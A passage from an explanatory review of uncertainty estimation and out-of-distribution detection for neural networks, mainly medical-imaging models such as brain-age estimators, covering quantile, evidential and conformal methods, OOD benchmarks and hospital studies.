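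This is aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from variation in the data. *Deep Evidential Regression* (Amini, Schwarting and colleagues, 2019) points out that a network trained this way does not represent its epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of relevant training data. Even the aleatoric estimate can be too small if the network overfits its training examples. *Imaging-derived biological age across multiple organs links to mortality* uses a simple network because a more powerful one could be overconfident.

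For a noise image, σ, like μ, is a by-product of training on other inputs. It may still be useful, because Kang and colleagues found that predicted spreads tend to widen on unusual images. Suppose the people in the training set have an average age of 52, with a standard deviation of 11. If noise made both outputs drift all the way to the best constant guess, the network would return 52 with σ = 11. The 95% interval would run from about 30 to 74, which should make a user suspicious. But the outputs often drift only part of the way, and some kinds of noise push predictions away from the constant guess, so the interval may not be wide enough to warn the user.

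### Age-Net and the 1.96 rule

Age-Net, a brain-age model, uses a predicted standard deviation to flag individual people. Armanious, Abdulatif and colleagues (*Age-Net*, 2020) first built a version that doesn't predict a standard deviation. It cuts each scan into slabs of six slices, estimates an age from each slab and the person's sex, and averages these estimates. Its average error on 50 healthy people was 1.96 years.

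Armanious, Abdulatif and colleagues (2021), in *Uncertainty-Based Biological Age Estimation of Brain MRI Scans*, describe the version with a second output for σ. It flags a person as an outlier if

|predicted age − real age| > 1.96 × σ,

where σ is also averaged over the slabs. The multiplier has nothing to do with the average error of 1.96 years. It comes from the bell curve, which has 95% of its area within 1.96 standard deviations of the mean.

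The researchers wanted to remove people with unusually old or young brains from the training data, so that the remaining people's real ages would be closer to the biological ages of their brains. They trained the network on part of the data, flagged outliers in the rest, reshuffled everyone and started again. They stopped after 18 rounds, when three in a row had produced no new outliers. By then, the rule had flagged every patient with moderate dementia, 73% of those with mild dementia, 65% of those with questionable dementia and 32% of the healthy people.

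The last figure counts everyone who was flagged at least once, so it can be well above 5% even though the rule is based on a 95% interval. If healthy people had an independent 5% chance of being flagged in each of eight rounds, 34% of them would be flagged at least once. The researchers removed only people who were flagged more than once.

The rule needs the person's real age, so it can't be used when the age is unknown, as in some forensic work. Hospitals normally know a patient's age, but the rule would still detect invalid scans poorly. If a noise image gets an estimate of 54 years with σ = 4, the threshold is 7.8 years. The rule would accept the image if the patient's recorded age were 50 and flag it if the recorded age were 75, although the image is equally meaningless in both cases.

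A larger σ raises the threshold, which makes the rule less likely to reject an invalid scan. With σ = 11, the rule would accept any real age within 21.6 years of the estimate. Rejecting scans with an unusually large σ would make more sense for detecting invalid ones, and it doesn't require the real age.

### Quantile regression

A bell curve is symmetrical, but errors in age estimates may not be. Quantile regression avoids assuming any particular shape. Instead of a mean and a standard deviation, the network estimates quantiles, such as the age below which 95% of people with similar scans would fall. For the quantile τ, a number between 0 and 1, the loss for an estimate q is

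τ · (y − q) if y is above q, and (1 − τ) · (q − y) if it is below.

For τ = 0.95, an estimate that is 10 years too low adds 9.5 to the loss, while one that is 10 years too high adds only 0.5. Suppose a share F of people are below the estimate q. A small increase in q raises the loss for these people in proportion to (1 − τ)F and lowers it for everyone else in proportion to τ(1 − F). The total loss is lowest when these two changes are equal, which happens when F = τ, so 95% of people are below the best estimate. The estimates for τ = 0.05 and τ = 0.95 together form a 90% interval.

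Quantiles also describe aleatoric uncertainty, since they show how much age varies among people with similar scans. Hahn and colleagues added epistemic uncertainty by combining quantile regression with Monte Carlo dropout, which repeats the calculation with a different random set of units switched off each time.

The network is small, with a single hidden layer of 32 ReLUs that receives about 40,000 measurements of grey matter. It estimates 101 quantiles at once. Separate models for each quantile can contradict each other, for example by putting the 90% quantile below the 80% quantile, but sharing one network made this so rare that the researchers never saw it. For each scan, the program draws 1,000 values, each time choosing a random quantile and switching off random units. The median is the predicted age, and the standard deviation is the uncertainty.

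Hahn and colleagues trained the model on 10,691 people aged 20 to 72 from the German National Cohort. They tested it on people from recruitment centres left out of training and on three other samples. BiDirect and MACS are German studies that include many people with depression, and IXI is a set of scans of healthy people from London. The table gives the median absolute error in years.

| Model | Left-out centres | BiDirect | MACS | IXI |
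|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantiles and dropout | 2.94 | 3.45 | 3.91 | 4.57 |
| Same network without uncertainty | 3.10 | 3.56 | 3.76 | 4.48 |
| Gaussian process regression | 3.05 | 3.74 | 4.15 | 5.03 |
| Relevance vector regression | 3.37 | 3.60 | 5.07 | 4.91 |

Adding uncertainty therefore had little effect on accuracy. The last two rows are older statistical methods that also provide intervals.

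Hahn and colleagues counted how often the intervals contained a person's real age, which a 90% interval should do for about 90% of people. The new model came close to this on the German cohort and BiDirect, and did better than relevance vector regression on MACS and IXI. The intervals from Gaussian process regression were much too wide in every sample. The new model's intervals were too narrow when it used only the quantiles or only the dropout, so both sources of uncertainty mattered.

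### What adjusting for uncertainty changed

Hahn and colleagues then divided each person's brain-age gap by the model's uncertainty for that person. An 8-year gap becomes 2 if the uncertainty is 4 years, but 1 if the uncertainty is 8 years. They gave two examples of how this can change a study's conclusions.

In the German cohort, the unadjusted gap was significantly related to body mass index (p = 0.008), but after the adjustment it no longer was (p = 0.70). In the second example, the unadjusted gap did not differ significantly between 1,541 people with major depression and 1,612 people from the general population (p = 0.20), but the adjusted gap did (p = 0.018).

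The researchers describe these as a false positive and a false negative that the adjustment corrected. The examples show that uncertainty can affect a conclusion, but not that the adjusted results are right, because nobody knows the true relationships. The effects were also tiny. Based on the reported statistics, body mass index explained about 0.07% of the variation in the unadjusted gap, and depression explained about 0.18% of the variation in the adjusted gap. A later paper from the same group also takes uncertainty into account, and it lists body mass index among the factors associated with accelerated brain ageing.

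Hahn and colleagues did not report any test on noise or on images without a brain. The German studies included only scans of sufficient quality. In one experiment, the researchers set the measurements for one brain region at a time to zero to find out which regions influenced the estimate, not whether damaged scans produced more uncertainty. A useful uncertainty estimate should have been much larger for the young people from Beijing, whose ages the model estimated badly, but the published interval results do not cover that sample.

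### Evidential regression

Monte Carlo dropout has to run the network many times for each image. Amini and colleagues developed evidential regression to estimate both kinds of uncertainty in a single run, without OOD examples in training.

Their network has four outputs, γ, ν, α and β, which describe a distribution over possible means and variances. The predicted age would be γ, and the two uncertainties, expressed as variances, are

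aleatoric = β / (α − 1) and epistemic = β / (ν(α − 1)).

One can think of ν as the number of imaginary past observations that support the prediction. If β = 50 and α = 3, the aleatoric variance is 25, so the aleatoric standard deviation is 5 years. The epistemic standard deviation is 1 year with ν = 25 and 10 years with ν = 0.25.

The training loss has two parts. The first is lower when the network assigns a higher likelihood to the real answers. The second is a penalty, λ · |y − γ| · (2ν + α), which is large when the prediction γ is far from the real answer y but ν and α indicate plenty of evidence. The designer chooses the weight λ.

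Amini and colleagues tested the method on depth estimation, in which a network estimates how far the object at each pixel of a photograph is from the camera. They trained the network on more than 27,000 images of indoor scenes, then gave it photographs of outdoor driving. Its uncertainty was clearly higher on the outdoor scenes, and it separated them from indoor scenes about as well as ensembles and dropout did. On indoor scenes, its uncertainty also matched its errors more closely than it did with ensembles or dropout.

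An MIT press release, reprinted in Lab Manager's *A Neural Network Learns When It Should Not Be Trusted*, reported that the network "consistently warned" that its answers for outdoor scenes were uncertain. The researchers were more cautious in their reply to reviewers, where they agreed that the method does not guarantee high epistemic uncertainty far from the training data and based their case on the experiments. The experimental result also depended on λ, since the uncertainty outside the training range shrank towards zero as they reduced the penalty. Every outdoor photograph still had a correct depth at each pixel, so the test involved unfamiliar inputs but not meaningless ones.

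### Why the epistemic estimate is unreliable

Meinert, Gawlikowski and Lavin (2022), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Evidential Regression*, showed that the training data cannot determine how the method splits uncertainty between its two kinds. The first part of the loss depends on the overall distribution of likely answers, and different combinations of ν and β can produce the same distribution. The table shows two such combinations for a brain-age network, both with α = 3.

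| ν | β | Aleatoric standard deviation | Epistemic standard deviation | Total standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 50 | 5.0 years | 1.0 year | 5.1 years |
| 0.25 | 10.4 | 2.3 years | 4.6 years | 5.1 years |

Both rows fit any set of real ages equally well, but the first suggests that the training data included many similar scans, and the second suggests that it included hardly any.

The penalty does not resolve this sensibly, because whenever there is any error, the loss is lower for a smaller ν, even on a familiar scan. For example, if the prediction is wrong by 4 years and λ is 0.01, the penalty is 2.12 for the first row and 0.14 for the second. Training that found the true minimum would push ν towards zero everywhere, whatever the data.

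In practice, training stops before this happens. Meinert and colleagues found that ν falls fastest where the network makes large errors early in training, so the final epistemic uncertainty mostly reflects how quickly the network learned each part of the data. This can usefully indicate difficulty, but it doesn't measure missing knowledge. The aleatoric estimate was also wrong, peaking at about 0.7 on artificial data whose noise had a standard deviation of 3.

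They also repeated the depth experiment with the ordinary Gaussian loss. The predicted standard deviation also separated indoor from outdoor scenes, although it should represent only aleatoric uncertainty. With longer training, it separated them better but matched the errors on indoor scenes less well. Much of the success of evidential regression may therefore come from something a simple predicted variance also provides.

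Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues (2024), in *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?*, extended the criticism to evidential classifiers and models of counts. They reasoned that epistemic uncertainty should reflect how much a network's prediction would change if it had been trained on a different sample of the same size. In simulations, they measured this directly by drawing 100 training sets and training an ordinary network on each. The evidential estimates differed substantially from these measurements, especially where there were no training data, and depended heavily on the strength of the penalty.

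A detector only has to rank inputs, so a poor measure of uncertainty can still be useful. Jürgens and colleagues think this probably explains the good OOD results of evidential methods. Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, similarly conclude that the methods can work well despite measuring uncertainty badly. Meinert and colleagues add that such a heuristic is still valuable if high uncertainty only leads to a person taking over.

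But even the rankings are not always good. *probly* (2026) compared many uncertainty methods on a ResNet-50 image classifier trained on ImageNet, and the evidential methods were among the worst at detecting OOD images. That test did not include regressors.

Researchers still use and modify the regression version. *Uncertainty Regularized Evidential Regression* (2024) changes the loss because the original network learns poorly from examples it assigns very high uncertainty. *Neuromorphic Monocular Depth Estimation with Uncertainty Modeling* (2026) compares evidential and Gaussian losses for estimating depth and still interprets the evidential outputs as the two kinds of uncertainty.

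### How conformal prediction works

Conformal prediction leaves the network unchanged and uses its errors on new people to calculate how wide an interval must be. The original version was impractical for neural networks because it required retraining for every possible answer. *Reliable uncertainty quantification for 2D/3D anatomical landmark localization using multi-output conformal prediction* (2025) traces the "split" version, which needs less computation, to work by Papadopoulos and colleagues in 2002.

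Split conformal prediction starts with a trained brain-age network and a calibration set, which contains n people whose scans played no part in training. The designer chooses an acceptable share of misses, a, such as 10%, and then follows four steps:

1. Run the network on each calibration scan and record the absolute error, sᵢ = |real age − predicted age|.
2. Sort the n errors from smallest to largest.
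3. Calculate k = (n + 1)(1 − a), rounded up to a whole number, and let q be the k-th smallest error.
4. For each new scan, report the predicted age plus or minus q.

With 19 people in the calibration set and a = 10%, k is (19 + 1) × 0.9 = 18. If the 18th smallest error is 6 years, the interval for a predicted age of 61 is 55 to 67.

This works because if the new person and the 19 calibration people come from the same source, the new person's error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 (smallest) to 20 among their errors. The interval contains the real age if the new error is no larger than the 18th smallest calibration error, which happens if it is among the 18 smallest of the 20 errors. The probability of this is 18/20, or 90%. In general, the probability is at least 1 − a, and if no two errors are equal, it is at most 1 − a + 1/(n + 1).

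The argument requires neither a bell curve nor an accurate network. An inaccurate network gets a wide interval. The width reflects all the errors on people like those in the calibration set, without separating errors caused by variation in the data from those caused by gaps in training.

The argument assumes exchangeability, which means that swapping the new person with any calibration person would not change the probabilities. A noise image breaks this assumption. If the network returns 54.3 years for noise, the program still adds and subtracts 6 and reports an interval of 48.3 to 60.3, which looks like the interval for a healthy person in their fifties. The interval may be more misleading than the single number, because it comes with a 90% guarantee that does not apply.

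The guarantee is also an average over people. If 80% of a hospital's patients are under 65, and the intervals contain the real age of 96% of these patients but 66% of the older ones, they still contain the real age of 90% of patients overall.

### Intervals that vary in width

A designer can make the intervals depend on the scan by dividing each calibration error by the network's predicted standard deviation, σ, before sorting. If the resulting q is 1.8, a scan with σ = 3 gets an interval of ±5.4 years, and one with σ = 11 gets ±19.8 years. *CUTE-MRI* (2025) uses conformal intervals based on a predicted standard deviation to decide when an MRI machine has collected enough data for a reliable measurement. A noise image gets a wide interval only if the network returns a large σ for it, so the conformal step does not correct a σ that is too small.

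Ernsting, Winter and colleagues (2023), in *From Group-Differences to Single-Subject Probability*, applied conformal prediction to the brain-age model of Hahn and colleagues, using 1,000 people from the German cohort for calibration. Their score measures how far a person's real age lies outside the interval that the network predicts:

s = max(lower limit − real age, real age − upper limit).

For an interval from 55 to 65, a real age of 68 gives a score of 3, and a real age of 60 gives −5 because it is 5 years inside the nearest limit. The calibration scores determine a correction q, which the program subtracts from the lower limit and adds to the upper one. If q is 1.5, the interval becomes 53.5 to 66.5. All intervals at the same confidence level get the same correction, whatever the image shows.

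The new model was about as accurate as the old one, with a typical error of 4.40 years on IXI compared with 4.57, and its intervals were more conservative. The statistical guarantees apply only on average, and a 90% interval is supposed to miss some people, so Ernsting and colleagues overstate the result when they conclude that the guarantees "hold for every participant". The guarantees also do not extend to BiDirect, MACS or IXI, because the calibration set came from the German cohort. Good results on those samples are evidence only about those samples.

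The researchers also used the intervals to calculate a score from −50 to 50 for how likely a person's brain is to have aged unusually fast. People with depression, bipolar disorder, mild cognitive impairment and Alzheimer's disease had higher scores than healthy people. But the people in the Alzheimer's dataset had an average age of 73, while the oldest person in the German cohort was 72. Many of them were older than anyone in the training or calibration data, so the guarantee did not cover their individual scores.

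### Adjusting for shifted data

Some conformal methods allow for differences between the calibration data and the inputs in use, for example by weighting the calibration errors. Suppose people over 70 make up 10% of the calibration set but 40% of a hospital's patients. Each older person's error then gets a weight of 4 and each younger person's a weight of about 0.67, and the program chooses q from the weighted errors. This works if age is the only relevant difference and the calibration set includes people of every age that the hospital sees. It can't work for noise, because no calibration scan resembles noise, so there are no relevant errors to weight.

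Other methods address data points that depend on one another. *Uncertainty Quantification Is Indispensable for Reliable Connectome-Based Graph Learning* (2026) reviews models that use maps of brain connections. It notes that such data routinely violate exchangeability because connected regions are related, and describes newer conformal methods that remain valid for individual regions or whole brain networks. Handling a known structure in valid data is a different problem from recognising an invalid scan.

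A third approach updates the intervals during use. Adaptive conformal inference, cited as a related method in *Uncertainty-Calibrated Prediction of Randomly-Timed Biomarker Trajectories with Conformal Bands* (2025), widens future intervals after a miss and narrows them slightly after a success. For a target of 10% misses, the program might lower *a* by 0.009 after each miss and raise it by 0.001 after each success, so that one miss balances nine successes. If a new scanner made a brain-age network less accurate, the intervals would gradually widen until about 90% of them contained the real age again.

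Adjusting the interval width after each prediction requires the true answer soon afterward. Real ages are usually available, but the program would compare the estimate for a noise image with the age of the person whose file contained it. If the two happened to be close, the program would count the interval as a success and make the next one slightly narrower.

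## How detectors compare on benchmarks and hospital data

Researchers usually test a new detector on OOD images they chose themselves, which makes published results hard to compare. *OpenOOD v1.5* reviews more than 100 papers and finds no consistent pattern in the datasets they used. It therefore runs about 40 methods on the same images.

### The OpenOOD benchmark

The benchmark has four parts, whose valid images come from CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, ImageNet with its 1,000 classes, and a smaller version of ImageNet with 200 of those classes. Each part also has "near" OOD images, which resemble the valid ones, and "far" OOD images, which don't. For CIFAR-10, the near images show other objects, such as apples and bottles, and the far images show digits, house numbers, textures and scenes. ImageNet's classes are so varied that the researchers could not sort OOD images by subject, so they counted a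 collection as near if detectors did badly on it. The gap between near and far results on ImageNet is therefore partly a result of that definition.

The table gives AUROCs for a selection of the methods. All except outlier exposure are detectors added to a network with ordinary training.

| Method | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 88.0% | 90.7% | 76.0% | 85.2% |
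| ODIN | 82.9% | 88.0% | 74.8% | 89.5% |
| Energy | 87.6% | 91.2% | 75.9% | 89.5% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 84.2% | 89.7% | 55.4% | 74.3% |
| Nearest neighbours | 90.6% | 93.0% | 71.1% | 90.2% |
| ReAct | 87.1% | 90.4% | 77.4% | 93.7% |
| ASH | 75.3% | 78.5% | 78.2% | 95.7% |
| Outlier exposure | 94.8% | 96.0% | not tested | not tested |

The detectors' ranking depends heavily on the dataset. ASH is the worst method in the table on CIFAR-10 and the best on ImageNet. The nearest-neighbours method drops from second place on CIFAR-10 to sixth on ImageNet's near images. ASH and ReAct also did much worse when the researchers replaced the convolutional ImageNet network with a vision transformer.

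Progress on near OOD images has been slow. On ImageNet, ASH beats a plain confidence threshold by more than ten points on far images but by only about two on near ones. The study's best result on near images, 82.2%, came from combining ASH with AugMix, which trains the network on blends of altered copies of each photograph.

Outlier exposure did best on CIFAR-10, but on CIFAR-100 it had an advantage only on near images, where it scored 88.3%. On far images it scored 81.4%, slightly below nearest neighbours (82.4%). The researchers note that its training outliers resembled one of the near test sets. They did not test the method on ImageNet because they could not easily find training outliers that didn't overlap with the test images.

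### Larger training sets

The confidence score did worse on the larger of OpenOOD's two ImageNet benchmarks, even though the network there had been trained on many more images. Both benchmarks use the same OOD images, but the score's near AUROC was 83.3% with 200 classes and 76.0% with 1,000. More classes probably make the task harder, because an unfamiliar animal is more likely to resemble one of them. The two networks also differed in size, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the training data.

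The researchers also tested two networks pretrained on much larger collections. DINOv2, which learned from images without labels, beat an ordinary ImageNet classifier of the same design in every OOD test. CLIP, which learned from images and captions, was clearly better on far images but not consistently better on near ones. Pretraining on more data therefore seems to help, although these networks also learned differently.

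### Results from 2025 and 2026

Some of the highest recent scores come from detectors built on CLIP. *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) reports that one such detector reached an AUROC of 96.7% on textures and 84.2% on NINCO, one of the two near collections for ImageNet. ReAct reached 91.9% and 81.8% with an ordinary ResNet-50 in *Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data* (2026). The CLIP detector's FPR95 on NINCO was still 60.9%, so it would accept most of those images at the usual threshold. It detected handwritten digits perfectly when the valid images were CIFAR-10 photographs.

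None of these test sets contains images like the output of a broken sensor. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) tested 21 detectors on 56 ImageNet classifiers, all with the ResNet-50 design but trained in different ways. Besides near-OOD and far-OOD photographs, its test images included digits, pictures of clothing, and synthetic images that imitate problems such as sensor failures.

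They found no detector that was best for every network. The type of OOD image explained 34% of the variation in AUROC, and the pairing of network and detector explained another 21%, far more than the network or the detector alone. Without the near images, the pairing's share rose to 33%. Results also varied more on the digits, clothing and synthetic images than on near images. An image that looks obviously wrong to a person is therefore not always easy to detect, and a hospital can't assume that a detector will work as well on its own network as it did in a published test.

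More accurate classifiers were not reliably better at detection either. Average AUROC rose with accuracy up to about 76%, the accuracy of the standard ResNet-50, then declined slightly. Training techniques that raise accuracy further, such as blending pairs of images, can change the internal activations that detectors like ReAct depend on. Krumpl and colleagues recommend detectors based on distances or feature statistics for networks trained in these ways.

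One of these, GRAM, compares activation patterns in many layers with those seen in training. It had the second-best average rank of the 21 detectors, but in OpenOOD it was among the worst, with a near AUROC of 61.7% on ImageNet. Part of the difference probably comes from the additional test images, which differ from photographs in the simple visual patterns that early layers measure.

### Detectors on an age-estimation network

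*OpenOOD v1.5* also tested three simple detectors on the face-age network described earlier, with textures and scenes as the OOD images. The network has a softmax weight for every age, so detectors designed for classifiers can run on it unchanged.

| Detector | AUROC, textures | AUROC, scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 58.4% | 39.7% |
| Largest logit | 59.6% | 41.5% |
| Energy | 45.3% | 63.7% |

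No detector beat chance on both kinds of image. Confidence and the largest logit were slightly useful on textures, but they usually ranked scenes as more normal than faces. The energy score had the opposite problem, beating chance on scenes but not on textures. So a designer who doesn't know which kind of image will arrive can't tell which detector to use.

Confidence may work badly here because it means something different for ages. Given a clear picture of a cat, a classifier should assign "cat" a probability near 100%, but nobody can reliably tell a face aged 40 from one aged 41. If the network spreads its probability evenly over ages 36 to 44, its confidence is only 11%, although the estimate may be excellent. A picture of a forest that gets 20% on a single age would then look more normal than the face.

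### Objections to the benchmarks

Some researchers object that developers tuned many published detectors, such as ODIN, on the same OOD sources used to test them. OpenOOD avoids this by tuning every detector on separate OOD images, whose classes do not appear in the test. That still requires OOD images, but *Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data* uses held-out ImageNet classes instead. With 50 classes held out, ReAct's average AUROC was 77.5% on the two near collections and 92.8% on the three far ones, compared with 77.4% and 93.7% in OpenOOD. Tuning on real outliers therefore seems to matter little for ReAct, though other detectors may depend on it more.

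Another objection is that some "OOD" test images show valid objects. A photograph labelled as a scene may contain a car, which is one of CIFAR-10's classes. If 10% of the OOD images were like this, a perfect detector would score them like valid images, so its AUROC would be only 95% and its FPR95 9.5%. A worse detector that rejected the cars because of their background would get a better score. OpenOOD's developers removed 1,203 images from one collection and 1,305 from another for this reason, and they use NINCO, a set of 5,879 images that researchers selected by hand. They also excluded two popular collections in which resizing had left visible traces, since a detector could use those traces to reject the images regardless of what they showed.

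A more basic objection is that users care about wrong answers, whatever their cause. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022) argues that researchers often say they want to catch a classifier's errors but then measure how well a detector recognises data from a different source. Suppose a classifier receives 900 valid photographs and 100 OOD images, and misclassifies 100 of the photographs. A perfect OOD detector rejects all the OOD images, but 100 of the remaining 900 answers (11%) are still wrong.

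*Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022) simulated such a perfect detector with two network designs and 27 OOD datasets. In most cases, the detector missed more than 7% of the network's errors. With some kinds of OOD data, it also rejected many images that the network had classified correctly, because a slightly altered image counts as OOD even if the network still recognizes what it shows.

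OOD detection and catching wrong answers can require different detectors. In the tests by Krumpl and colleagues, the confidence score separated correct from incorrect answers on valid photographs with an AUROC of 84.8%, while GRAM was at chance (50.0%). *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection* (2026) notes that methods optimised for OOD detection generally do worse at catching wrong answers.

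The objection is weaker for meaningless inputs, because no answer to a noise image is correct, so rejecting the image always catches an error. It can also be useful that GRAM's score doesn't track whether the classifier is right. Krumpl and colleagues found that the confidence score separated OOD images from correctly classified photographs with an AUROC of 90.7%, but from misclassified ones with only 67.7%. For GRAM, both figures were 89.7%. A hospital might want a radiologist to read a difficult scan but a technician to repeat a corrupted one, and confidence alone can't reliably distinguish the two. Running both kinds of check would catch more faults but raise more false alarms.

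Researchers also disagree about whether a detector should accept altered but valid images. OpenOOD's developers think it should accept a blurred photograph of a dog. When they added blurred, restyled and newly collected photographs to the valid images, the near AUROC of most detectors on ImageNet fell by more than ten points. In medicine, rejecting such images may be safer. In Vakli and colleagues' study, head movement made people's brains look seven or eight years older. A detector that accepted those scans because they still showed a brain would not have prevented this error.

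*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* argues that detectors based on a classifier's features or logits make errors that refinement cannot remove. These detectors test whether an image produces unusual features or low confidence, rather than whether it comes from a different source.

### Benchmarks with medical images

Most of the detectors above came from research on ordinary photographs. *OpenMIBOOD* (Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues, 2025) tested 24 of them on medical images, using three classifiers. One classifier distinguishes people with Alzheimer's disease from healthy people using brain MRI. Its near OOD images were scans of people with strokes or brain tumours, and CT scans of brains. Its far OOD images were MRI scans of hearts and abdomens. A second classifier identifies instruments in videos of gallbladder surgery, and its far OOD images came from inside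 the bowel and from eye operations.

| Detector | Brain MRI, near | Brain MRI, far | Surgery, far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 53.5% | 78.5% | 32.5% |
| Energy | 49.4% | 69.7% | 34.3% |
| ReAct | 70.2% | 77.5% | 25.9% |
| ASH | 76.5% | 91.5% | 65.1% |
| Nearest neighbours | 97.7% | 100% | 37.8% |
| Mahalanobis, last layer | 96.2% | 100% | 51.5% |
| Mahalanobis, many layers | 99.5% | 100% | 98.5% |

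The energy score ranked an image of a heart or abdomen as more unusual than a valid brain scan in only 70% of pairs, while three of the distance-based detectors ranked every pair correctly. This order is almost reversed on ImageNet, where the many-layer Mahalanobis detector was close to chance on images close to the training data. Gutbrod and colleagues suggest that medical images vary less and have fewer classes, so their features form tighter groups.

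On the surgery videos, 18 of the 24 detectors did worse than chance on far images. The classifier was often more confident on strange images than on valid ones. For example, its average confidence when it answered "grasper" was 79% on valid images and 94% on images of robotic surgery on pigs, one of the near OOD sets. It was also very confident that images of the bowel contained no instrument, and may often have been right.

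The many-layer Mahalanobis detector's success calls for some caution, because it learned how to weight the layers from examples of OOD images and seems to respond mainly to differences in equipment and staining. In the third benchmark, which uses microscope images of tumours, it was much worse at detecting a different tumour type from the same laboratory and scanner. This matters less for detecting a broken sensor, which would probably change the simple visual patterns that early layers measure.

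*Safeguarding AI in Medical Imaging* (2025) describes another detector that combines several layers. It applies a normalising flow to features from five stages of a ResNet-18 rather than to the pixels. The detector scored 93.8% on a collection of small medical images, compared with 85.5% for confidence.

Medical studies don't always agree. *Few-shot out-of-distribution detection for automated screening in retinal OCT images* (Araújo, Aresta and colleagues, 2023) describes an earlier comparison on chest X-rays in which ODIN was clearly the best method and, in one setting, the Mahalanobis distance did worse than plain confidence.

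### The Mass General Brigham Alzheimer's classifier

Research datasets usually exclude poor scans, so tests on routine hospital scans are especially useful. In *Adversarial confound regression and uncertainty measurements to classify heterogeneous clinical MRI*, Leming, Das and Im (2023) trained ten networks to recognise Alzheimer's disease, using 17,076 routine brain scans from Massachusetts General Hospital. Their training method discouraged the networks from relying on age, sex, four scanner settings and five other factors, such as marital status. The system averages the ten networks' probabilities and answers only if one class gets at least 90%.

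| Test scans | Scans answered | Accuracy when answering | Accuracy on all scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 5,564 of 18,914 (29.4%) | 90.2% | 73.6% |
| Massachusetts General, from 2019 | 548 of 1,463 (37.5%) | 92.5% | 75.8% |
| Brigham and Women's, from 2019 | 367 of 1,531 (24.0%) | 93.5% | 75.2% |
| Other hospitals, from 2019 | 285 of 681 (41.9%) | 90.5% | 80.2% |
| Groups matched by age, 55 and over | 706 of 3,948 (17.9%) | 79.2% | 57.9% |

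The system was clearly more accurate when it could decline to answer, but the reported figures imply that it would have classified about two thirds of the declined scans correctly. The last row, where ages are matched, is a fairer test of whether the networks recognise the disease itself. In the full set, people with Alzheimer's differ in age from the others, so a network can gain accuracy by recognising old brains. With matched ages, the system answered fewer than one scan in five and got about a fifth of those wrong.

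An ensemble without the special training answered 47% of all scans with 85.8% accuracy. Part of the new method's higher accuracy may therefore come from answering fewer scans.

Leming and colleagues call the declined scans out-of-distribution, but they did not check whether those scans differed from the training data. All of them were brain scans, and a familiar scan with ambiguous signs of disease would also get an average probability near 50%. The rule does not seem to have mainly detected unfamiliar sources, because the system answered a larger share of the recent scans from other hospitals than of those from the hospital where it was trained. The study supports abstention as a way to avoid errors, but it provides no evidence about noise or other invalid files.

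### Radiotherapy scans

van Lente, Pluim and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing online adaptive radiotherapy with uncertainty based segmentation error and out-of-distribution detection*, studied a network that outlines the prostate, bladder and rectum on MRI scans before radiotherapy. They used 151 scans of 26 patients for development and 65 scans of 10 other patients for testing. The OOD data were scans of 10 healthy volunteers, made with a different type of MRI that gives different contrast.

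One study used Monte Carlo dropout with 50 runs per image and measured how much the results disagreed. The average disagreement over a whole scan was higher for every volunteer than for any patient, so a threshold could have separated the two groups perfectly.

This result is encouraging, but the test was small. A detector that caught only 74% of such scans would still catch ten out of ten about 5% of the time. Van Lente and colleagues also acknowledge that they tested only one kind of OOD data and that the groups differed in anatomy as well as contrast, partly because the patients followed a drinking schedule that filled their bladders.

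The volunteers' scans were unfamiliar to the network rather than meaningless, and it still outlined the bladder partly correctly. Its outlines had an overlap score of 78% with an expert's, compared with 95% on patients' scans (100% is a perfect match).

### Skin lesions that fit neither class

A classifier can also receive an image of the expected type that belongs to none of its classes. Young, Fernandez and colleagues (2021), in *Stress testing reveals gaps in clinic readiness*, trained networks to distinguish melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from ordinary moles. They then tested the networks on images of two other skin conditions, with 132 actinic keratoses and 1,518 seborrheic keratoses. These images were OOD because they belonged to neither class, and very near OOD because they also showed skin lesions.

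The main model was less confident on keratoses than on moles, but about as confident on keratoses as on melanomas. A confidence threshold that rejected most of the keratoses would therefore also have rejected many of the melanomas.

The researchers also trained networks with the gamblers loss, which lets a network assign some probability to abstaining instead of to a class. These networks did not reject keratoses more often than melanomas, and their trade-off between how often they answered and how accurate they were did not differ significantly from that of ordinary networks. The result fits the objection that a network trained only on valid images never learns to decline an invalid one.

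Confidence thresholds also transferred poorly between clinics. Young and colleagues had calibrated the model on other images, but on 101 lesions from a veterans' hospital, the confidence threshold that should have given 90.7% accuracy gave 77.2%.

Training on examples of conditions the network would otherwise not see may help more than a new loss function. Araújo and colleagues trained a network on 2,343 retinal scans to recognise stages of one eye disease, and tested it on 295 scans of people with three other diseases. The AUROC rose by about 10% to 93.7% when they showed the network eight outliers per class during training and scored images by the distance between their features. A clinic could use this method for conditions it knows about, but not for unforeseen faults.

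### Tumours outside the reference collection

In *Enhancing Clinical Classifier Robustness with Deep Representation Learning Based OOD Detection*, Alom, Tran and colleagues (2026) trained a network on DNA methylation data from 832 samples of sarcomas, which are tumours of bone and soft tissue. DNA methylation is a pattern of chemical marks on DNA that differs between tumour types. They used methylation data from brain tumours as the OOD data. Their detector finds the main direction in which each class's features point, then flags samples that match none of these directions.

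The detector separated brain tumours from valid samples with an AUROC of 97.5%. At a threshold that caught 95% of the brain tumours, it also flagged about 7% of valid samples. In the reverse test, with brain tumours as the valid class, the AUROC was 95.7%. A nearest-neighbour method did almost as well in both tests.

The two collections came from different versions of the measuring device, so the detector might have responded to differences between the devices instead of the tumours. However, samples from tumour types in both collections mostly got low unusualness scores, which suggests that the device was not the main cause of high scores.

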